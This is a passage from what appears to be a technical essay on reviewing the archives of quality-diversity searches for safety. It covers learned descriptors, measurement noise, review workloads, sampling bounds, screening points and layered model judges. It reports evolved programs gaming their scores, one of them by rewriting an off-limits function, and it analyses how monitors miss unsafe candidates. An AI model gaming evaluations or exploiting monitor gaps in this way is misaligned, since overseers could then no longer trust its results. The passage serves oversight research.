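A search can also learn its own descriptors from what the candidates' sensors record. In *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, Grillotti and Cully (2021) tested AURORA, an algorithm that does this with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input into a few numbers and rebuild the input from them. Those numbers, ten by default, become the descriptor. AURORA requires a minimum distance between archived candidates instead of using a fixed grid, so the within-cell condition becomes a condition on neighbours. A reviewer can judge neighbours together only if they are alike in safety.

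The experiments used three simulated tasks, with 20 runs of each version of the algorithm:

- A wheeled robot drove through a maze, and the autoencoder received a picture of the whole maze at the end of the run.
- A six-legged robot walked for three seconds, and the autoencoder received a picture taken from above at the end.
- A robot arm pushed a puck around a table, and the autoencoder received 50 successive positions of the puck.

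For comparison, Grillotti and Cully ran the same kind of search with a hand-designed descriptor, the final position of the robot or puck. They divided the possible final positions into a 40 × 40 grid and counted the squares each search reached. AURORA reached nearly as many squares as the hand-designed version on all three tasks, without being given final position as a descriptor.

AURORA also found variety that the hand-designed descriptor could not express. The pucks in its archive took a wider range of paths to the same final area. With more than two learned dimensions, the six-legged robot ended up in a wider range of orientations, and in some runs it rolled onto its back. A robot can end in the same position upright or on its back, so a reviewer who looked only at final position would have missed the difference. This is fairly good evidence that learned descriptors can separate behaviours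 that nobody thought to name, at least in simple simulations, though none of the tasks involved a hazard.

These descriptors are hard for a reviewer to interpret because their axes have no names. If an entry has the value 0.3 on the fourth axis, the reviewer can find out what that means only by looking at the pictures or paths of several candidates along that axis. This is practical if the search has saved them, but the reviewer is still guessing what the axis measures.

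The axes also change during a run, because AURORA retrains its autoencoder at iterations 10, 30, 60, 100, 150 and so on, and recomputes every descriptor in the archive each time. If a reviewer marks a region as dangerous at iteration 60, different behaviours may occupy it at iteration 100. Reviewers can avoid this by marking individual candidates or keeping a copy of the old autoencoder, but both take planning.

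Similar behaviours can also end up far apart. In the maze, a version with two learned dimensions placed some robots far from each other although they had finished in almost the same spot. Missing data can't explain the gaps, because the picture contained the same information as the final position. When Grillotti and Cully trained a new autoencoder from scratch on the same archive, the layout became more orderly, which suggests that the piecemeal training had caused the disorder. A reviewer who found one bad candidate in the original layout and blocked its neighbours would have missed others that did nearly the same thing.

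A learned descriptor is still a projection. The autoencoder compresses each picture of 64 × 64 coloured pixels from 12,288 numbers to ten, and it learns by trying to rebuild the whole picture. In a similar picture of the delivery robot's surroundings, a person who covers 20 pixels takes up 0.5 per cent of the image, so the autoencoder can leave that person out with almost no effect on its score. If the camera takes its only picture at the end of the run, that picture may show no trace of an earlier shove.

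Reviewers could start with the candidates whose observations the autoencoder reconstructs worst. Paolo and colleagues treat these candidates as surprising, since a large error suggests that the autoencoder was trained on few others like them. It would be safer not to use this score to steer the search as well. When Grillotti and Cully chose parents by surprise, coverage in the six-legged task fell after 5,000 iterations. They suspect that the archive filled with outliers, which then spoiled the autoencoder's training.

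### Labels assigned by a model

A third option is to have a trained model describe each candidate in terms people already use. An early example is the Innovation Engine, a search for images. According to Grillotti and Cully, its descriptors were the labels predicted by AlexNet, a neural network trained to recognise objects in photographs. A reviewer could look up "prison cell" in the archive and see what the search had produced under that label.

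*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that people could recognise many of the images as the intended objects. The researchers entered a selection in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming, where it was accepted and won an award. The exhibition accepted 35.5 per cent of submissions and gave awards to 21.3 per cent. This shows that a search guided by model labels can produce things that people value, but the award does not establish that the labels were correct.

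*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) describes a more direct test, with language models in place of the image classifier. The models wrote new opinion pieces, short stories and poems by varying old ones, then rated each text's quality and the attributes on which the texts were meant to differ. When people judged the results, the researchers found "a strong alignment" between the human and machine judgements. The people also saw an improvement in quality and diversity.

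This kind of descriptor is the most convenient for a reviewer, because a designer can ask for a quality that would be very hard to write as a formula, such as how considerate a robot seems, and get an answer in plain words. However, the evidence comes from a favourable setting, since a model judging a poem has the whole poem to work from. A model labelling a robot or a program has only some record of what it did, and the label will miss anything the record leaves out, such as a shove.

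The labels also describe only the attributes that someone chose to ask about. A model told to sort controllers by driving style might label a dangerous one "brisk", which is accurate but doesn't show that the controller is dangerous.

Rare errors matter more in a search than in ordinary use, because the search keeps the best-scoring candidates in each cell, including any placed there by mistake. Suppose a model labels the delivery robot's controllers as careful or careless and wrongly calls 2 per cent of the shovers careful. If shovers are 5 per cent of the million controllers, 1,000 of them are mislabelled, making up about 0.1 per cent of the controllers labelled careful. With the same bell curves as before, however, they would be the fittest in about 2 per cent of the careful cells, 20 times that share. This figure excludes their offspring, which may inherit whatever misled the model.

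Repeating the test may not correct such an error, because a model that misreads a certain kind of behaviour may misread it every time. A team could check a sample of the labels by hand, preferably from the elites, where the errors accumulate. If a model also decides which candidates may run, an error in that decision does more harm than a wrong label.

### Measurement noise

The discussion so far assumes that descriptor measurements are accurate. In many searches they aren't, because the sensors are imprecise or the starting conditions vary, and the search measures each candidate only once. A candidate may therefore be in the wrong cell.

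Suppose random error in the delivery robot's measured speed and height has a standard deviation of half a bin for each. On average, a single run then gives the right speed bin about 61 per cent of the time, and the right cell, which requires both bins to be right, about 37 per cent of the time. Averaging several runs helps, but the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. With 25 runs per controller, about 85 per cent of controllers would be placed in the right cell, but the search would need 25 million runs instead of a million.

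An elite archive can do worse than this because it selects for lucky evaluations. In *Extract-QD Framework*, Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot that walks on four legs while a faulty sensor reports three. If no three-legged robot can match its speed, it takes and keeps the three-legged cell, so the final archive has no real three-legged walker in that cell. They call the resulting archive "not trustworthy", and researchers in this field usually call it an illusory archive.

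In 2020, Flageat and Cully measured how often noise puts solutions in the wrong cell. They added random noise to the fitness and descriptors in three tasks: a standard mathematical test problem, a simulated robot arm and a simulated six-legged robot. The grids had about 10,000 cells. After each search, they re-evaluated the contents of every cell 50 times to find out where they belonged. With ordinary MAP-Elites, less than 20 per cent of the elites were in the right cell.

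Their alternative, Deep-Grid, keeps 50 candidates in each cell. A newcomer replaces one of them at random, even if the newcomer's fitness is lower, so a lucky score doesn't protect a candidate for ever. Candidates that really belong in a cell tend to produce offspring that land there too, and these gradually take over the cell. Deep-Grid misplaced only about 20 per cent of its cells, without repeating any runs during the search. However, its average fitness is somewhat lower, and a reviewer faces up to 50 candidates in a cell instead of one.

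*Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) compared more algorithms on four simulated robot tasks and re-evaluated the archived candidates 512 times. Ordinary MAP-Elites had the least accurate archive records. On three of the four tasks, even a version that generated every candidate at random had more accurate records. This is because MAP-Elites keeps making slight variations of good candidates until one gets a lucky result.

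The same paper also found, more worryingly for safety, that MAP-Elites tends to favour candidates whose behaviour varies a lot from run to run, because an erratic candidate can land in many cells and so has more chances to survive. On the two tasks where candidates differed in reliability, algorithms that re-tested their archives kept more reliable candidates than MAP-Elites did. An ordinary archive may therefore collect the candidates whose stored descriptors are least useful for predicting what they will do next.

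These problems have workable remedies. Flageat, Huber and colleagues use a quarter of each generation's runs to re-test archived candidates, so a generation that would have tested 128 new candidates tests 96 and re-tests 32 old ones. When they added this to an established algorithm for training walking robots, the true quality and variety of the archive improved on all three tasks tested, with no extra runs. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) alters the candidates in a finished archive so that they are more likely to stay in their cells, which improved quality and coverage by at least 50 per cent. According to Flageat, Huber and colleagues, that method needs at least ten times as many evaluations as its rivals.

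Re-testing makes the stored descriptor more accurate, but it can hide danger if the archive keeps only an average. Flageat and Cully (2023) warn that averaging each dimension separately can mislead when a candidate has two distinct ways of behaving. If a controller drives in speed bin 4 in half its runs and bin 16 in the other half, its average is bin 10, where it never drives.

Rare behaviour disappears even more completely. Suppose a controller shoves people in 1 run out of 100. There is a 99.4 per cent chance that 512 runs will include at least one shove. But Flageat and Cully use the median of the 512 runs to find a candidate's typical behaviour, and about five shoves would hardly affect it. For a safety review, the search should also save the worst run, or a record of every run. The extra runs would then both place the candidate correctly and give its faults more chances to appear.

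### Adding a descriptor for the hazard

One obvious way to address the projection problem is to include the hazard in the descriptor. The delivery robot's designers could add the greatest force that the robot exerts on a person during the run, with one bin for forces below 50 newtons and another for forces of 50 newtons or more. The controller that steps round people and the one that shoves past them would then be in different cells. Apart from measurement noise, all controllers in the same cell would have the same safety classification under the 50-newton rule.

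Adding a descriptor dimension for a hazard works well if people can name and measure the hazard. If every cell at or above the limit stayed empty, reviewers would also know that no run had recorded a force that high. But the extra dimension makes the grid larger. With two bins, it turns 400 cells into 800.

Making force a dimension of the grid would also cause MAP-Elites to search for the best controllers that shove people hard and keep up to 400 of them. If the whole grid filled up, half of all parents would come from the dangerous side. That might suit a team using a sealed simulation to study how robots could become dangerous. A team that wants safe robots would do better to record the force beside each entry without making it a dimension of the grid. It could then reject candidates above the limit or at least stop them from becoming parents.

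Objective hacking is also still possible. If shoving saves time, the fittest controllers below the limit may be those that push people with 49 newtons. Recording the actual force would let a reviewer notice controllers clustered just under the limit, which the bin's name would not show.

Designers cannot choose descriptors to detect hazards that nobody has foreseen. Krcah's second measure was meant to correct a known fault, that motionless towers scored well, but somersaulting creatures then scored well instead. The simulator also limits what designers can measure. If it represents people as posts fixed to the floor, for example, a measure of how often people fall over will always be zero.

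Learned descriptors can help a little, as they did with the robot that rolled onto its back. They might put an unexpected behaviour in a region of its own, where a reviewer could find it. But suppose the delivery robot learns to save time by leaving parcels in front of a fire exit. Its speed, height and contact force would all look normal, and an autoencoder might treat the parcels as a minor image detail. To catch the problem, somebody would have to watch the run and know that the door was a fire exit.

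## How many entries reviewers would have to check

The surest way to catch such problems is to watch every run, which is feasible for a small archive. Suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes on each entry, which is enough to look at the stored numbers, watch the controller drive for a while and write down a verdict. The delivery robot's archive has at most 400 entries, so one person could review them all in about 67 hours, or less than two working weeks.

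### The number of cells

The figure of 400 comes from multiplying 20 speed bins by 20 height bins. In general, if a descriptor has m dimensions and the designer divides them into b₁, b₂ and so on up to bₘ bins, then

number of cells = b₁ × b₂ × … × bₘ

and every added dimension multiplies the total. A delivery robot with six descriptors of 20 bins each would have 20⁶ = 64 million cells. At ten minutes per cell, a full grid would take about 10.7 million hours to review, or some 5,300 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. Training people to work faster would not help much. Even if they became ten times as fast, a single extra descriptor with 20 bins would more than cancel the gain.

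*Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme case, in which a descriptor with 50 dimensions and only two bins per dimension has 2⁵⁰, or about 1.13 × 10¹⁵, cells. The pointers that record where each cell's contents are would take up 4 petabytes of memory before the search stored a single candidate. One person checking that many entries without a break would need about 21 billion years.

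Program searches tend to use much smaller grids. *RankEvolve* (2026), which describes a search for better ways to rank documents, uses two dimensions, program length and how much a program's text differs from the rest of the population. Each island has its own grid, so the total number of cells is the number of islands times the square of the number of bins per dimension. With 12 islands and 10 bins per dimension, for example, there would be 1,200 cells, which would take 200 hours to review.

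### Filled cells

Reviewers only have to check filled cells. Each evaluation fills at most one new cell, so an archive can't have more entries than the search has had evaluations. After a million evaluations, the grid of 64 million cells would be at least 98 per cent empty. Reviewing its entries would take up to 167,000 hours, or about 83 working years, which is far less than the 5,300 years for a full grid but still far too long.

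Real archives can be even smaller, as an experiment with a simulated robot in a maze shows. *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016) describes each robot by points along its path. The shortest descriptor had two numbers, the coordinates of the robot's final position. The longest had 1,000, the coordinates of 500 points. Fitness was how close the robot came to a goal in the centre, and each search had 200,000 evaluations.

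They compared ordinary MAP-Elites with their own version, CVT-MAP-Elites, in which the user chooses the number of cells in advance, whatever the number of dimensions. It makes the cells before the search begins:

1. Scatter the chosen number of centre points at random in the behaviour space, along with a much larger number of sample points.
2. Assign each sample point to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of its sample points.
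4. Repeat the last two steps until the centres are well spread out.

Each cell is then the region closer to its own centre than to any other, a division called a centroidal Voronoi tessellation. The search works like ordinary MAP-Elites, except that a new candidate goes to the cell with the nearest centre.

The table gives median results over 30 runs, with 5,000 cells for CVT-MAP-Elites. The number of entries is the reported share of filled cells times the number of cells, and the hours are based on an assumed ten minutes per entry.

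| Numbers in the descriptor | Cells in MAP-Elites | Entries in MAP-Elites | Hours to review | Entries in CVT-MAP-Elites | Hours to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,041 | 3,600 (72%) | 600 | 3,650 (73%) | 610 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 5,300 (9%) | 890 | 2,300 (46%) | 380 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 5,200 (0.5%) | 870 | 2,000 (40%) | 330 |
| 50 | 1.13 × 10¹⁵ | Too large to run | – | 1,900 (38%) | 320 |
| 250 | Too large to run | – | – | 1,800 (36%) | 300 |
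| 1,000 | Too large to run | – | – | 1,800 (36%) | 300 |

Between the first and third rows, the number of cells in the ordinary grid grew about 200-fold, but the number of entries grew by less than 50%. The size of the behaviour space is therefore a poor guide to how much reviewers would have to check. The product formula gives only an upper limit on the number of entries, and with many dimensions the actual number can be thousands of times smaller.

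The number of entries to review also depends on how the search mutates parent solutions. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) ran a six-legged robot search with 10,000 cells and 500,000 evaluations, varying only the mutation method. The final archives held between about 4,000 and 7,300 entries, which would take between 660 and 1,210 hours to review. A team can't know the number of entries before the run, but with CVT-MAP-Elites it can choose the maximum.

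### The price of fewer cells

Limiting the number of cells does little harm to the search. Vassiliades and colleagues tested the maze archives in 16 altered mazes, each with only one open route to the goal. Even with the 1,000-number descriptor, the best robot in a typical archive came within 10 units of the goal, the robot's own radius, in every maze.

In their second experiment, a six-legged robot had to walk as fast as possible. When the descriptor grew from 6 to 24 numbers, the best speed found by ordinary MAP-Elites fell from 0.47 to 0.16 metres per second, but with CVT-MAP-Elites and 10,000 cells it fell only to 0.44. The pattern was similar after the researchers removed one of the robot's legs. They explain that in a huge grid nearly every candidate gets its own cell, so weak candidates survive and take up search time as parents. With fewer cells, more candidates compete for each one.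 A designer may therefore want a smaller archive for reasons unrelated to safety.

Using fewer cells makes each one broader, so reviewers learn less about the behaviours it covers. Vassiliades and colleagues write that an elite from a big niche will "reign" on more solutions. If the six-descriptor delivery robot had 400 cells instead of 64 million, each would cover as much of the behaviour space as 160,000 of the old ones. If such a cell were a box, it would span about 37 per cent of the range on every axis, or more than seven of the 20 bins. The reviewer would watch one controller and learn little about the slower, taller or heavier ones that had lost to it. Controllers with the same descriptor can differ in safety even in a narrow cell, and a broad cell also hides differences that a finer grid would have shown.

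A coarse archive can lose many distinct structures, as a search for crystal structures illustrates. In *Illuminating the property space in crystal structure prediction using Quality-Diversity algorithms*, Wolinska, Walsh and Cully (2024) used an archive of 200 cells based on a crystal's stiffness and its band gap, which affects how it conducts electricity. Before searching, they checked which cells known structures would fall into. The 99 known forms of silicon dioxide fell into only 28 cells, so even a perfect search could keep no more than 28 of them. The 34 known forms of titanium dioxide fell into 29 cells. The same number of cells can therefore be enough to keep most of the known forms of one material but only a minority of another's.

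Where the designer puts the centres also matters. For the maze, Vassiliades and colleagues used only sample paths that the robot could physically follow, moving at most two units per step. This is sensible, because otherwise most cells would represent impossible journeys. But if a candidate exploited a simulator fault to jump through a wall, no cell would represent that path. The algorithm would put the candidate in the cell with the nearest ordinary path, where it would look normal.

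The maze result is good evidence that a small archive can remain useful, but weak evidence that one is easy to approve. An archive passes the maze test if one entry reaches the goal, whereas a safety reviewer needs every entry that might run or reproduce to be safe.

### Reviewing clusters

If many entries are variations on a few designs, reviewers might check some examples of each design instead of every entry. Vassiliades and Mouret found that elites tend to have similar genotypes (the settings that the search mutates). They call the region of genotype space where elites gather the "elite hypervolume", and compare the similarity to that between fruit flies and humans, which share about 60 per cent of their genes despite living very differently.

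They used two measures, both scaled by the largest possible distance between genotypes. Spread is the average distance from an elite to its nearest neighbour, and similarity is 1 minus the average distance between all pairs of elites. When spread is low, the elites form a single group if similarity is high and several groups that are far apart if it is low.

Spread fell as the search went on in all three tasks: a standard mathematical problem, a robot arm with 12 joints and the six-legged robot. Similarity rose in the first two, so those elites were gathering in one region. It did not rise for the six-legged robot, and Vassiliades and Mouret conclude that the good gaits seem to be split into several clusters. Reviewers would therefore have to find the clusters first, and a single "typical" gait could mislead them.

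Designers already use a similar method to choose between products. In *Prototype Discovery using Quality-Diversity*, Hagg, Asteroth and Bäck (2018) group similar solutions into classes and show the user one prototype of each. The user picks a class, and the next round searches within it. They tried this on wing sections and car mirrors, where a prototype only has to give an engineer a fair idea of the class.

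Checking a sample from each cluster could save safety reviewers a lot of time. If an archive has 7,200 gaits in 40 clusters of 180, checking five gaits from each cluster takes 33 hours, compared with 1,200 hours for the whole archive. Reviewers will find a fault that a whole cluster has inherited in the first gait they check from it, but they have less than a 3 per cent chance of finding a fault that only one gait in the cluster has.

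The elite hypervolume is also a reason to distrust clusters of genotypes. Elites occupy different cells because they behave differently, so if their genotypes are close together, similar genotypes don't guarantee similar behaviour. Programs that differ by only a few characters can behave differently. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes several runs in which the search for memory-saving rules produced a program that sorted the parts of a model's working memory by importance but had lost the short piece of code that selects the top ones. The program kept everything, so it got the same score as a model with no compression. A reviewer who grouped programs by the similarity of their text would probably have put it with programs that did compress the memory.

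Clustering by behaviour avoids this problem but needs a rule for what counts as similar. In one archive, Wolinska and colleagues used matching software to sort the crystals into 49 groups, some of which filled several cells with near-copies. This would have spared a reviewer much repetition. But they warn that the software may treat different structures as equivalent because they set it to be tolerant. A stricter setting would separate more of these structures and leave the reviewer with more groups to check.

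### Reviewing a sample

A random sample requires no judgement about which entries are alike. Suppose a share p of the archive is unsafe and reviewers check n entries at random. The chance that all n are safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible at the usual 95 per cent level, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which drug researchers use when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, it works for samples of more than 30.

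If reviewers check 300 random entries, which takes 50 hours, and find none that are unsafe, they can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 1 per cent of the archive is unsafe. This percentage hardly depends on the archive's size, as long as the archive is much larger than the sample. But the number of unsafe entries that may remain grows with the archive, and 1 per cent of a 64-million-entry archive is 640,000 entries.

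A larger sample lowers the limit in proportion. With 30,000 clean reviews, which would take 5,000 hours, the limit falls to 0.01 per cent, so the archive could still contain up to 6,400 unsafe entries. If it contained only one, reviewers would have to check 95 per cent of the archive to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Sampling is a good way to estimate the rate of unsafe entries, but it can't show that there are none unless reviewers check nearly the whole archive.

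The rule overstates how many unsafe entries a small archive could contain, because a sample of 300 covers most of the archive. If reviewers check 300 of the delivery robot's 400 controllers and find them all safe, the rule gives an upper limit of four unsafe ones among the 400. An exact calculation that accounts for the archive's size lowers the limit to two. But the reviewers could check the remaining 100 in just 17 more hours.

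The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every unsafe entry they look at. If a ten-minute review catches only half of the unsafe controllers, the limit after 300 clean reviews doubles to 2 per cent, or 1.28 million entries in the large archive. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes a similar point about medicines, that readers should check how thorough the detection methods were before drawing strong conclusions from a count of zero.

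People easily overrate such a count. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* describes a search for pieces of RNA that occur in liver cancer but not in healthy tissue. By one criterion, 981 candidates seemed absent from healthy tissue. After the researchers allowed for the number of healthy samples, the evidence supported absence for only 8. A small sample will usually miss a rare piece of RNA, so failing to find it there is weak evidence that healthy tissue lacks it.

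Random samples are still useful because they can show that a fault is common, which would be reason enough to stop a search. They also give a representative view of the archive, which a selection of interesting entries would not. But they are a poor basis for approving an archive in which one bad entry could do serious harm.

### When approval expires

All these calculations treat the archive as finished, but during a search it keeps changing. Sheth and colleagues put the consequence into a formula. Let h(A) be the harm that an artifact A would do, and let Mₜ be everything the observer has learned by time t. The estimated risk is the average harm the observer expects:

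Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ]

The artifact is acceptably safe if this is no greater than some threshold ε. Approval fails over time if there are two later artifacts, A′ and then A″, for which

Rₜ(A′) ≤ ε and Rₜ(A″) > ε.

Suppose harm for the delivery robot means the chance of injuring someone in a day's work, and the threshold is 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 evaluations, the reviewers have watched many controllers that drive at moderate speed. The next few controllers will be much like these, and the reviewers put their risk at 1 in 10,000. Controllers from the end of the run may drive at speeds nobody has watched yet, and the reviewers' best estimate of their risk is 1 in 200. The reviewers can approve the next few controllers, but that approval doesn't cover the rest of the run.

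The formula describes a way approval can fail, but does not prove that it always will. Novel discoveries can be harmless, since a search for melodies could surprise its listeners forever without hurting them. Sheth and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a parallel formula about alignment with human values does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. Still, reviewers who can't predict what the search will produce have no good reason to assume it will be as safe as what they have already seen.

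In one 1,500-iteration run of the search for memory-saving programs, the best program at iteration 1,073 was a sensible rule that scored 90.7. A reviewer would have been right to approve it. By iteration 1,264, the search had discarded it in favour of a cheat, one of the programs that kept everything, which scored 95.6. The new program came from a different line of descent and had rewritten a function that the researchers had marked as off limits. Those 191 iterations probably took less than a day, since the whole run had a time limit of seven days.

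An approval based on a sample can quickly lose its value as the archive changes. Suppose reviewers check 300 entries, find none unsafe, and estimate that at most 1 per cent of the archive is unsafe. The search then replaces a tenth of the entries. Nobody has checked the new ones, so in the worst case all of them are unsafe and the upper limit rises to 11 per cent.

Reviewers can fix this without starting again by sampling 300 of the new entries. If all 300 are safe, at most 1 per cent of the new tenth is unsafe, and the limit for the whole archive falls to 1.1 per cent. The confidence falls to at least 90 per cent, because both estimates now have to be right. This works only if the archive records when each entry arrived, which standard MAP-Elites does not do. Each check takes another 50 hours, and reviewers have to finish it before the search has replaced the next tenth.

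### The pace of production

Whether reviewers can check every entry depends heavily on the kind of search. The main run in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* produced a program about every 8.5 minutes on one graphics processor. A reviewer who takes ten minutes per program would almost keep pace during working hours, but would fall further behind if the search ran overnight.

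The longer run completed its 1,500 iterations within the seven-day limit. Reviewing every program would have taken 250 hours, or a week's work for about six people. But only about 180 programs passed the tests and entered the archive, and one person could have checked those in 30 hours. That person might well have caught the cheat on the day it appeared, because a score equal to an uncompressed model's is suspicious. For a search of this size, reviewing every new archive entry is realistic, though it would miss anything a rejected program did while running.

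Ten minutes may be too little for a program of several hundred lines. Researchers with more programs to read have not tried to read them all. Pelleriti and colleagues had 10,672, which would take nearly 1,800 hours at ten minutes each. They used a language model to sort every edit into nine types and had people label a sample of 200 without seeing the model's answers. The model and the people chose exactly the same labels for 74.5 per cent of the edits. Pelleriti and colleagues consider the overall agreement substantial, but they report that the model failed on edits that make a program depend on outside software, which a safety reviewer would particularly want to know about. Only 104 edits in the whole collection were of this type, so a purely random sample of 200 would have contained about two.

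Searches on simulated robots would be much harder to review. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues say that a typical search for six-legged gaits uses 20 million evaluations and yields about 15,000 gaits. At ten minutes per entry, reviewing the archive alone would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person, and reviewing a full log would take 3.3 million hours. Comparable runs by Vassiliades and colleagues each took more than 24 hours on a 12-core computer from 2015, and a faster computer would widen the gap between search time and review time.

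A team could instead make the search wait for its reviewers. Sheth and colleagues suggest budgets that limit how complex or novel each artifact may be compared with the last, so that people can follow the changes, but they don't test the idea. A simpler rule would prevent new entries from becoming parents until somebody has checked them. In the longer program search, about 26 entries arrived per day, which would take a little over four hours to review. The search could have used older parents overnight, perhaps without losing much time. For the six-legged robot, the same rule would lengthen a run from days to more than a year, even if reviewers checked only the 15,000 gaits that survived to the end and none of those that were replaced earlier.

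## Screening candidates before and after they are run

When people can't review every entry before the search builds on it, software has to do most of the checking. A team can place an automatic screen at four points: before a candidate runs, before it enters the archive, before it becomes a parent, and before anyone uses it outside the search. A screen can prevent only the harm that comes after it, but an early screen has less evidence to work with.

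### Four screening points

The table shows what each screen could do about a delivery robot controller that shoves people.

| Screen | Evidence available | Harm it can still prevent | Harm it comes too late to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before evaluation | The controller's settings or code, and its parents' records | All of it, including injuries during the test run | None |
| Before admission | Also a recording of the test run | The controller's entry into the archive, and so its offspring | Injuries during the test run |
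| Before breeding | Also any repeat tests | Further offspring | The test run and existing offspring |
| Before release | Everything on record about the controller and its relatives | Injuries outside the search | The test run and the controller's influence on the archive |

In a sealed simulation, a robot that shoves someone injures nobody real, so the team can run every controller and use the recordings as evidence. A physical robot can injure someone in its first test, and only screening the controller beforehand can prevent that. But a list of joint settings reveals little about how a robot will behave around people. Programs are easier to screen before they are run, because software can search their code for things like network calls.

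In MAP-Elites, an unsafe elite that is barred from breeding still keeps lower-scoring safe candidates out of its cell. Suppose a controller that shoves people delivers 12 parcels an hour and the best careful one in the same cell delivers 11. If the team only bars the first from breeding, the careful one never enters the archive and the cell contributes nothing more to the search. Rejecting the dangerous controller at admission leaves room for the careful one. In program searches, a ban on breeding must also keep the unsafe program out of the inspiration programs in the prompt, or the language model can still copy from it.

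*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a system with checks at several of these points. Its agent rewrites its own harness, the code that connects a language model to its tools. Before a new harness runs, a check rejects any edit outside the harness. The tests run in isolated sandboxes, and software then scans the recordings for cheating. The researchers keep these safeguards where the agent can't edit them, and they recommend that people review the code before using it. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) suggests that each agent take safety tests before writing the next version, but the paper's own tests focused on capabilities.

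In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of screening point matters. Language models repeatedly rewrote small programs that had to check a user's permission before acting. A typical improvement was to store the permission and check it again only when the user's access token changed. This passed every test and used fewer resources. After four rounds, the researchers introduced a new kind of permission that could lapse without the token changing. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had produced, 22 became unsafe. The original programs, which checked permission every time, still worked.

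The researchers then followed 72 runs, with three different models as editors, for six more rounds. In each round they recorded which program the system chose to run and which it chose as the parent to rewrite, for a total of 432 choices of each kind. When the system used old test results for both choices, 132 of the programs it chose to run were unsafe. Retesting only the parents removed every unsafe parent but left all 132 unsafe programs among those chosen to run, so it cannot replace screening programs before they are run. Retesting only the programs about to run removed all 132, although 46 of the parents were still unsafe.

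Old scores caused a similar problem in archives. In a second experiment, which used parts of OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, old scores kept an unsafe program in first place in 22 of 48 runs, even though each of those archives contained a correct program. After the researchers refreshed the scores, all 48 runs chose programs that were correct on the same tests, but 5 of these programs failed on new combinations of events, and 3 of those 5 failed by doing something unauthorised. The tasks were small and artificial, and real tests will sometimes be wrong, but the result is a good reason to store the test version with every pass and to repeat the tests when conditions change.

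A screen also needs a rule for when nothing passes. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed. In all 14, keeping the current program left an unsafe one running, while going back to the original was safe.

### Tiered review

Sheth and colleagues suggest arranging monitors in layers, so that those needing few resources check everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable ones that need more. For the delivery robot, a simple rule could check the force sensor in every run, a language model could read the records of runs that look odd, and a person could watch the runs the model flags.

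Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a working version for a system that improves the instructions given to language models, mostly for reviewing contracts. Let S be the current instructions and p a proposed change. M(p) is 1 if the change passes a set of mechanical checks, T(p) is 1 if a language model approves it, and R is the share of training cases that the system gets right. The system applies the change only if

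M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1

and keeps it only if

R(S with p) ≥ R(S).

The mechanical checks run first, so the model doesn't spend time on obvious failures. A change that fails these checks stays rejected, and the model can also reject changes that pass.

Rare hazards make even an accurate judge produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a log has 1,000,000 entries, of which 100 are unsafe, and a model judge catches 95 per cent of the unsafe entries and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the safe ones. Then

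- unsafe entries flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- safe entries flagged: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
- total flags: 10,094, of which 95, or 0.94 per cent, are correct
- unsafe entries missed: 5

People could check the flagged entries in about 1,680 hours at ten minutes each, compared with 167,000 hours for the whole log. But they would see about 105 false alarms for every real hazard, and might start to approve entries without much thought. If the hazard were more common, with 5 per cent of entries unsafe, 83 per cent of the same judge's flags would be correct, although it would miss 2,500 unsafe entries.

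A second, more expensive judge could recheck the 10,094 flags. If it has the same error rates as the first judge and its mistakes are independent, it would leave about 190 entries flagged, nearly half of them unsafe, and a person could check these in 32 hours. Like any added layer that can clear candidates, it would also clear some unsafe ones, in this case about five, bringing the total missed by the two judges to about ten.

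It is therefore better to set the first layer to flag too much. If it catches 99 per cent of the unsafe entries and flags 10 per cent of the safe ones, the second judge has about 100,000 entries to read. People then have about 1,094 flags to review, which takes 182 hours, and the two layers together miss about six unsafe entries. These figures assume that the judges make different mistakes, which is doubtful if both use similar language models.

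People are unlikely to find the missed entries through spot checks. With five unsafe entries among 989,906 unflagged ones, a random sample of 300 has about a 0.15 per cent chance of including at least one.

### The reliability of model judges

The example's error rates are realistic for catching unsafe cases but optimistic for false alarms. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares a model judge's verdicts with a person's on 855 pairs of responses, each with one from an agent without memory of earlier work and one from an agent with it. For the agents without memory, the judge caught 79 of 83 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe ones, or 4.5 per cent. For the agents with memory, it caught 175 of 177 unsafe responses but wrongly flagged 112 of 678 safe ones, or 16.5 per cent.

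In a log of a million entries with 100 unsafe ones, those two false alarm rates would produce about 45,000 and 165,000 false flags. Checking the flags by hand would take about 7,600 hours in the first case and 27,500 hours, nearly 14 working years, in the second. Changing what the agents could remember nearly quadrupled the false alarms, and an open-ended search changes its candidates far more than that.

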